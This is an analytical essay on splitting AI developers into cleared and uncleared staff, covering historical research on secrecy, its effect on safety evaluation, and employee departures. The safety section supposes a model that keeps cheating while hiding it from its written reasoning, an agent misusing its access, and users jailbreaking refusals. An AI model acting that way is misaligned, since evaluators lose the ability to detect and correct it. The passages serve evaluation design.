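Two historical studies measure the effect of secrecy on research across many organisations. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the US patent office's secrecy orders during the Second World War, which covered more than 11,000 patent applications. Inventors could not disclose or patent these inventions until the order ended, and could go to prison for disclosing them. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications, about three-quarters of the total, and 6,353 of those eventually became patents. The study leaves out the Manhattan Project's own patents, many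 of which stayed secret after the war.

The government cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so inventions from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years and those from 1945 for months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, then checked whether the gap between them changed over the war.

Among inventors without wartime government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. By another of Gross's estimates, they received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference was largest among citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on inventions but not to have permanently suppressed the ideas.

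Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Those that received many secrecy orders in one field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government contracts accounted for most of the effect. The chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues of 1944 and 1946 included almost none of the new terms from secret patents, compared with about 10% of those from ordinary patents.

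The policy seems to have protected secrets. New technical words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only after the orders ended.

A barrier inside one AI developer would do less damage than these orders in some ways. The orders barred a company from selling or patenting its own invention, which gave it a reason to work on something else. A developer that hides a training method from uncleared staff can still use it in products. Gross also found no detectable effect on later citations to the inventions of government research contractors, who could get permission to share secrets with trusted suppliers. That suggests the loss may be small when the people who need a secret can still get it, although the contractors also had the government as a customer, which may help explain the result.

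Gross cites newer studies in which wider or faster access to patent documents increased local patenting, citations and licensing. These studies also concern information passing between organisations, so they don't show what would happen if one team at a developer stopped talking to another.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the barrier that the First World War created in 1914 between scientists in Allied countries, such as Britain, France and later the United States, and those in Germany and its allies. Journals arrived late and organisers cancelled conferences. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the separation by boycotting their German colleagues.

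The study combined lists of the world's university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After the First World War began in 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the other side fell by about 85%, relative to work from home. Citations to older work from the other side did not fall in the same way, so the drop probably happened because scientists no longer knew about their former colleagues' new work, rather than because they refused to cite it.

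Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on domestic research. American biochemists had depended heavily on work from the other side, while American biologists had not. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers each year than they would have if their output had kept pace with the biologists'. The result held after the study controlled for the war's general disruption of each field and group of countries.

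Scientists who depended on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much as those who depended on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times as much among the more productive half of scientists as among the less productive half. Scientists who had relied on the other side also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations.

These scientists resemble uncleared researchers who lose access to their own company's best methods. Suppose 70% of a developer's researchers are uncleared and half of those had relied on work that is now restricted. If that half lost 30% of their output, as the biochemists did, the developer would lose about 10% overall. This happens to match the slowdown Aschenbrenner used as an example, but it is only a rough guide because it uses published papers as a measure of AI progress and leaves out any gain or loss among the cleared staff.

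A split would also be less complete than the wartime barrier. It would mostly block information in one direction, since cleared researchers could still read what everyone else writes. The two sides would share an employer, a cafeteria and probably a lot of code. But AI methods change much faster than biochemistry did in 1914, so an uncleared researcher's knowledge could go out of date within months.

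### What safety researchers could no longer check

Safety researchers could end up in either the cleared or the uncleared workforce. Those who test whether a model could help build a weapon would probably be cleared, because their work comes closest to classified and export-controlled information. Those who study whether models deceive their users do work unrelated to that information, so a company trying to keep its access list short might leave them out. Outside evaluators would have even more trouble getting access. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests American developers' models, presumably employs many people whom US export law counts as foreign persons.

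An evaluator outside the barrier might still be able to question the finished model. That is often enough to discover that it gives dangerous advice. Other checks require things that a developer might restrict:

| What the evaluator wants to know | What they need to see |
|---|---|
| Whether the model had already learned the answers to a test | The training data |
| Whether training rewarded the model for hiding bad behaviour | The training method and what it rewarded |
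| What happens inside the model when it gives a suspicious answer | The weights, or measurements from the running model |
| When a bad habit first appeared | Copies saved earlier in training |

Suppose a developer trains a model by penalising it whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop mentioning it. An evaluator who knows about the penalty will distrust reasoning that never mentions cheating, but one who doesn't know may take it as a good sign. As at Oak Ridge, someone able to recognise the danger would lack the information needed to do so.

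A barrier could also give some safety researchers more access than they have now. A company that would never show its full training method to 300 employees might show it to five cleared reviewers. The reviewers would have to include people who know how to look for deception, and the company would have to let them work with the training team from the start. They would also need a way to warn uncleared colleagues, and the warning signs that government nuclear experts wrote for Anthropic's engineers are a useful model.

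### Models that carry secrets across the barrier

Earlier secret projects had to control people, documents and equipment. An AI developer also has to control its own models, because a model can take in information on the cleared side and output it to uncleared staff.

Suppose a developer trains an internal coding assistant on all of its code, including a restricted program that selects training data. When an uncleared engineer asks the assistant why their own data program works badly, it suggests an improvement that comes from the restricted program. The engineer has not opened a forbidden file and may not realise that the suggestion was secret. If 2,000 uncleared employees each send 200 requests a day, and one answer in 100,000 reveals something restricted, the company averages four leaks a day.

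A cleared scientist who visits an open laboratory knows roughly what not to say and can go to prison for saying it. A developer can train a model to refuse certain questions, but people find ways around such refusals, as they did in the Fable 5 jailbreak.

The safer approach is to leave restricted material out of the training data. The assistant can still read a restricted file when a cleared employee asks about it, as long as the system first checks that employee's permission and keeps nothing from the conversation for other users. Leaving the material out makes the assistant somewhat worse for everyone, since it is never trained on the company's best code. The developer would also have to decide what is restricted before training begins, because a method that becomes secret in June may already be in a model trained in May.

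Withholding code from uncleared researchers does not hide everything about a training method. They can study the finished model's behavior and guess how the company trained it. They can also train a second model on its answers, which may copy some of its abilities without revealing the method. A sufficiently capable model may also derive a restricted idea independently. OpenAI and Anthropic had to consider this possibility when they limited what their models could do in cryptography.

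### AI agents and the size of the cleared group

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write most of the code at leading developers. At the rate METR measured, the length of the software tasks they can complete grows roughly tenfold in a year.

It seems to follow that a small cleared group could do work that once needed a large one. Suppose a restricted project used to take 100 people, who spent 70% of their time writing code and running experiments and the rest deciding what to try and judging the results. If agents did all the coding and ran all the experiments, 30 people could do the rest. If checking the agents' work took another 10% of the original effort, the project would need 40 people. The developer would have 60 fewer people to clear and could exclude non-citizens from the project with less disruption.

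This is an inference that METR's tests of individual tasks do not establish. Agents may write code faster than they come up with good research ideas, and a developer loses ideas when it excludes its best people. Competitors also have agents, and if one lets all its researchers use them on every problem, a cleared group of 40 could still fall behind.

Each of the 40 people would also have to supervise much more work than they could have written themselves. If they approve changes they don't have time to understand, they will be in much the same position as Microsoft's digital escorts.

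AI agents must have the same access limits as the employees who direct them, and agents on opposite sides of the barrier must never share a memory. But an agent can misuse its access even when its user is trustworthy. A clearance investigation can't assess that risk because it covers a person's debts, relatives and past conduct, so the developer would have to rely on tests of how the agent behaves. The people best able to design those tests may be safety researchers whom the barrier excludes.

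## Do divided companies lose people?

A safety researcher may leave because the barrier excludes them. A colleague with full access may leave because they are tired of reporting every holiday abroad, and an engineer who has nothing to do with the restricted work may leave because they don't want the company to help the military.

Employees would leave a divided company for different reasons. Those outside the barrier can lose interesting work, as well as status and promotions, to colleagues with access. Those inside have to accept rules about their private lives, their publications and their next jobs. People on either side can object to government or military work on moral grounds. The evidence is clearest for moral objections, because several objectors have publicly explained why they resigned. Most of the evidence on lost work, lost status and restrictive rules is about how people feel,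 not whether they resign.

### Losing the interesting work

An uncleared researcher who joined a developer to work on its next model has much less reason to stay if only cleared colleagues may work on it. Scientists turned down Los Alamos fellowships during the Wen Ho Lee controversy, but they were recruits rather than existing staff.

There is far more evidence on scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), it mostly targeted academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese links in grant applications. The government publicly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. The department dropped the name in early 2022. Most scientists of Chinese descent kept their work, so they lost less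 than an excluded AI researcher would, but they learned that the government distrusted people like them.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 of these scientists between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had received them) | 45% |
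| Felt unwelcome in the United States | 35% |
| Wanted to contribute to US leadership in science | 89% |

The survey probably overstates the alarm, because its sample was not random and, according to the study, frightened people may have been more likely to answer and to stress the harm. Government policy was also not the only cause, since 83% of respondents had experienced insults outside work in the past year. Those who had thought about leaving may not have been close to doing so.

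The published version of the study, from 2023, also counted people with Chinese surnames who left the US, identified by a US address on their first papers and a foreign one on later papers. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and by 75% after the China Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong, compared with 48% in 2010.

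Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because departures were already rising. If the 75% is the rise from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 people left in 2018, after growth of 6.6% a year since 2010. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than actually did. The China Initiative probably caused some of those 800 extra departures, but the pandemic and China's growing research budgets may have caused some too.

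#### Later counts

The number of scientists returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to a 2026 working paper by Ru and colleagues, summarised in the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. More than half of all the returnees came from the United States. The paper covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so it is only an indirect guide to AI. A CNN tally by McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong found at least 85 scientists who had left the United States for full-time posts at Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts. The tally doesn't measure what share of scientists left.

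The best figures for AI researchers are much lower. Sheehan and Zhuang found that only 13 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers had left US institutions in six years. Xie and colleagues surveyed a different group, 61% of whom were thinking about leaving, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat intentions as forecasts. Pay may explain part of the difference, since Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times those at China's big technology companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). The few who leave can still matter a great deal. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies and two took leading roles at large technology firms.

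All these studies count only people who leave the country or move to a foreign institution, which seriously limits their use to an AI developer. A US citizen who responded to the survey by Xie and colleagues had quit a university post because of what the respondent saw as an anti-Chinese atmosphere, but had stayed in the United States. A researcher who left Anthropic for Google after losing access to a project would not be counted either. Changing employer is much easier than moving to another country, so a split could drive far more people out of a company than out of the United States.

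Some of those who stay may also do less, which a developer would miss if it looked only at resignations. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, into scientists' links with China. Scientists who had previously worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said their research had suffered and that they were reluctant to start or continue projects in China.

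### Status and promotion

Costas and Grey, in *Secrecy at Work* (2016), argue that a secret divides people as well as hiding information. Somebody has to decide who may know it, and those who know it become a group. They add that people often value information because it is secret, as well as keeping it secret because it is valuable. A research project could therefore gain prestige when a company restricts access to it, even if it is no more important than before.

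One of Costas and Grey's examples is Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, which grew from about 200 staff to almost 10,000. Staff could not tell friends or spouses about their work, and they learned not to ask colleagues about theirs. Most did not know what their own work was for. Costas and Grey also studied accounting and consulting firms, where people heard about prestigious assignments through informal networks. People outside the right network did not hear about these assignments, so they could not ask for them.

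At an AI developer, a senior scientist without access might know less about the company's plans than a junior engineer with it, and might not hear about a new team until it was full. Costas and Grey illustrate a theory but do not measure resignations. Bletchley's staff were also serving their country in a war, which is a stronger reason to accept not knowing things than most companies can offer.

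Formal promotion could be unequal even if nobody intended it. Suppose 50 of a developer's 200 researchers are cleared and 10 senior posts open up, six of which require access. Cleared researchers get those six and, if everyone is equally able, one of the other four. That gives them a 14% chance of promotion (seven posts for 50 people), while uncleared researchers have a 2% chance (three posts for 150 people). An ambitious person who can't get a clearance would have good reason to look for a job elsewhere.

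The evidence is better on how secrecy affects the people who keep the secrets. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) reports seven studies with a total of 12,211 participants. Keeping a secret for an employer made people feel more isolated but also gave them a sense of status. People who felt more isolated tended to be more stressed, while those who felt more status tended to find their work more meaningful.

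One of the seven studies used a 2016 survey of about 8,400 US federal employees, 35% of whom had jobs that involved national security secrets or had recently been asked to sign a non-disclosure agreement. On a five-point scale, this group scored 0.06 points higher for stress and 0.13 points higher for meaning than others in the same agency. Both differences are small. Across the whole sample, having a job that involved secrets had almost no correlation with job satisfaction.

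Secrecy by itself therefore doesn't seem to make most insiders unhappy. But the survey reached only people who were still in their jobs, so it missed anyone who had quit over the secrecy. In another of the studies, people who kept a secret from some of their colleagues felt more isolated than people who kept one only from outsiders. The difference was modest, but a split would create secrets between colleagues.

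### Private burdens on the people inside

A clearance brings continuous vetting, travel reporting and a lifelong duty to keep classified information secret. These rules burden some people more than others. Someone with parents in Mumbai has to think about the travel rule before every visit, while someone whose family all lives in Ohio may hardly notice it.

Xie and colleagues asked 445 scientists why they meant to avoid federal grants, and 84% said they feared legal liability for errors in forms and disclosures. The clearance questionnaire requires far more personal detail than a grant application, so a naturalised researcher could reasonably turn down a cleared job for the same reason. However, the survey covered people avoiding an application, so it isn't evidence that cleared staff resign.

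Restrictions on speaking may matter more to senior researchers than the drug rules that LawAI worries about. International Business Times, citing Axios, says the most sought-after AI researchers have considerable freedom to talk publicly about their work and competitors. Some also received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars during the previous year's recruiting battle. People with that much bargaining power can refuse or leave a cleared job more easily than an aircraft engineer can.

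Aschenbrenner wanted to reduce researchers' freedom to leave. That would be hard for a developer in California, where state law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. Limits on publishing can discourage researchers from leaving even without such an agreement, because someone who spends three years on secret methods has little to show the next employer except a job title. Low turnover in a cleared group would therefore not prove that its members were content. Comparisons with defence contractors are also hard to interpret, because their cleared staff chose that kind of career and can often take their clearances to another contractor.

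### Moral objection to military work

The best-known protest took place at Google in 2018 over Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to help analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. Google's parent company then had about 85,000 employees, so roughly one in 20 signed and one in 7,000 resigned. Google responded that June by announcing that it would not renew the contract and publishing principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google dropped the rule against weapons in February 2025.

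In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. On 1 May the Pentagon named it as one of eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). At least four people then announced that they had left or were leaving over Google's military work:

- **June.** A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, saying that management had lost its moral compass, as Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported.
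- **July.** Alex Turner published an account of trying to stop the deal from inside Google DeepMind. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes drafting limits for government contracts and taking the matter to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, before the company signed.
- **Early October.** Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto what the Pentagon did with its models and seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used them.
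- **Later in October.** Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries.

Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC also spoke to others who had resigned or were about to. Google replied that it reviewed its public-sector contracts consistently, gave staff safe ways to raise concerns and banned retaliation. Liguori said people there feared retaliation anyway, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, which cites the BBC.

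These resignations are good evidence that military work makes some people leave, because those who resigned gave it as their reason. The resignations are too few to show that it has weakened Google DeepMind, which has thousands of employees. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts Liguori with a wave of researchers who quit AI developers because they feared that AI might turn against humanity.

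Liguori's case also suggests that separating military work would not satisfy every objector. She had joined in 2023 and worked on AI for routing electricity through power grids. The day after Google announced its classified contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. A separate cleared team can spare other employees from working on weapons, but they still work for a company that does. The separation also makes Kirsch's complaint harder to answer, because uncleared staff can't see how the military uses their models.

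Whether a company loses people depends partly on the type of split. Because clearances depend on classified contracts, a developer that wanted them only to protect its training methods would have to take on government work, and some of its staff would object. A US-person rule or a company access list doesn't require a government customer. OpenAI's staff, for example, complained about the Pentagon agreement but not about the company's older system of project tents.

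### The June order and the cryptography pause

Nobody has publicly traced a resignation from Anthropic to the June 2026 order, but that is weak evidence that the order did no harm. The order lasted only 18 days, and employees could expect to profit from the company's planned stock market listing if they stayed. Staff on H-1B visas need a new employer to sponsor them before they can safely quit. Someone could also have begun looking for another job in June and left months later without explaining why.

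Accounts of the cryptography pause report how much time was lost but not how many staff left. The pause was still recent in early December, and a mathematician might wait a few months to see whether the work resumes before deciding whether to leave. A permanent clearance rule would put much more pressure on non-citizens to leave, because they would know that waiting was pointless.

### What might keep people

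A parallel promotion track would let uncleared researchers reach the most senior grades, with the same pay, based on work they are allowed to see. It would help most if the company also reduced the number of senior posts that require access. In the earlier example, if only two of the 10 posts required it, cleared researchers would have an 8% chance of promotion and uncleared ones 4%, a twofold gap instead of a sevenfold one. Senior titles would not remove the prestige that Costas and Grey think secrecy itself creates.

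Rotation would move people between restricted and open work every year or two. It could make people in restricted work less isolated and stop them from becoming a permanent elite. It suits a company access list much better than clearances, which take too long to obtain and would exclude non-citizens. People who rotate out of restricted work still know its secrets and have to watch what they say to their new colleagues.

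Open research is the most promising way to keep uncleared staff, and the weapons laboratories have long used it to recruit. It has to be work that a good scientist would choose. A developer could reserve a fixed share of its computing power for projects that need no special access, and let the researchers publish the results. Publishing would make those researchers better known and easier for rivals to hire, but a company that kept them obscure would probably lose them for other reasons. A developer that restricted all its training methods would have little open research to offer.

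Telling candidates about the limits before they join is fair and takes little effort. Slepian and colleagues tested something similar by showing full-time workers an advertisement for a job that either required secrecy or did not mention it. Those who read about secrecy expected more isolation, status and meaning but not more stress, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business. In the federal survey, however, people with secret jobs reported slightly more stress. A sentence in an advertisement may therefore be too little warning. A developer could describe an ordinary week in the job, including what employees could tell a partner and how they would report a trip abroad.

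Early warning can't help people who joined before the rules changed. Liguori had been at Google DeepMind for almost three years when it signed the classified contract. For existing staff, a developer could announce such a contract before signing it, offer transfers, and let people who leave say why. Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, which must make it harder for management to learn what its staff think.

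A developer could check whether any of this works by counting resignations separately for people with and without access. If 10% of 150 uncleared researchers normally leave each year, the company expects 15 departures, but chance alone will often move that number by three or four. A rise to 15% would mean 22 or 23 departures, barely enough to stand out after a full year. Asking people why they are leaving, and whether they would have stayed with access to the work, would give an earlier warning.
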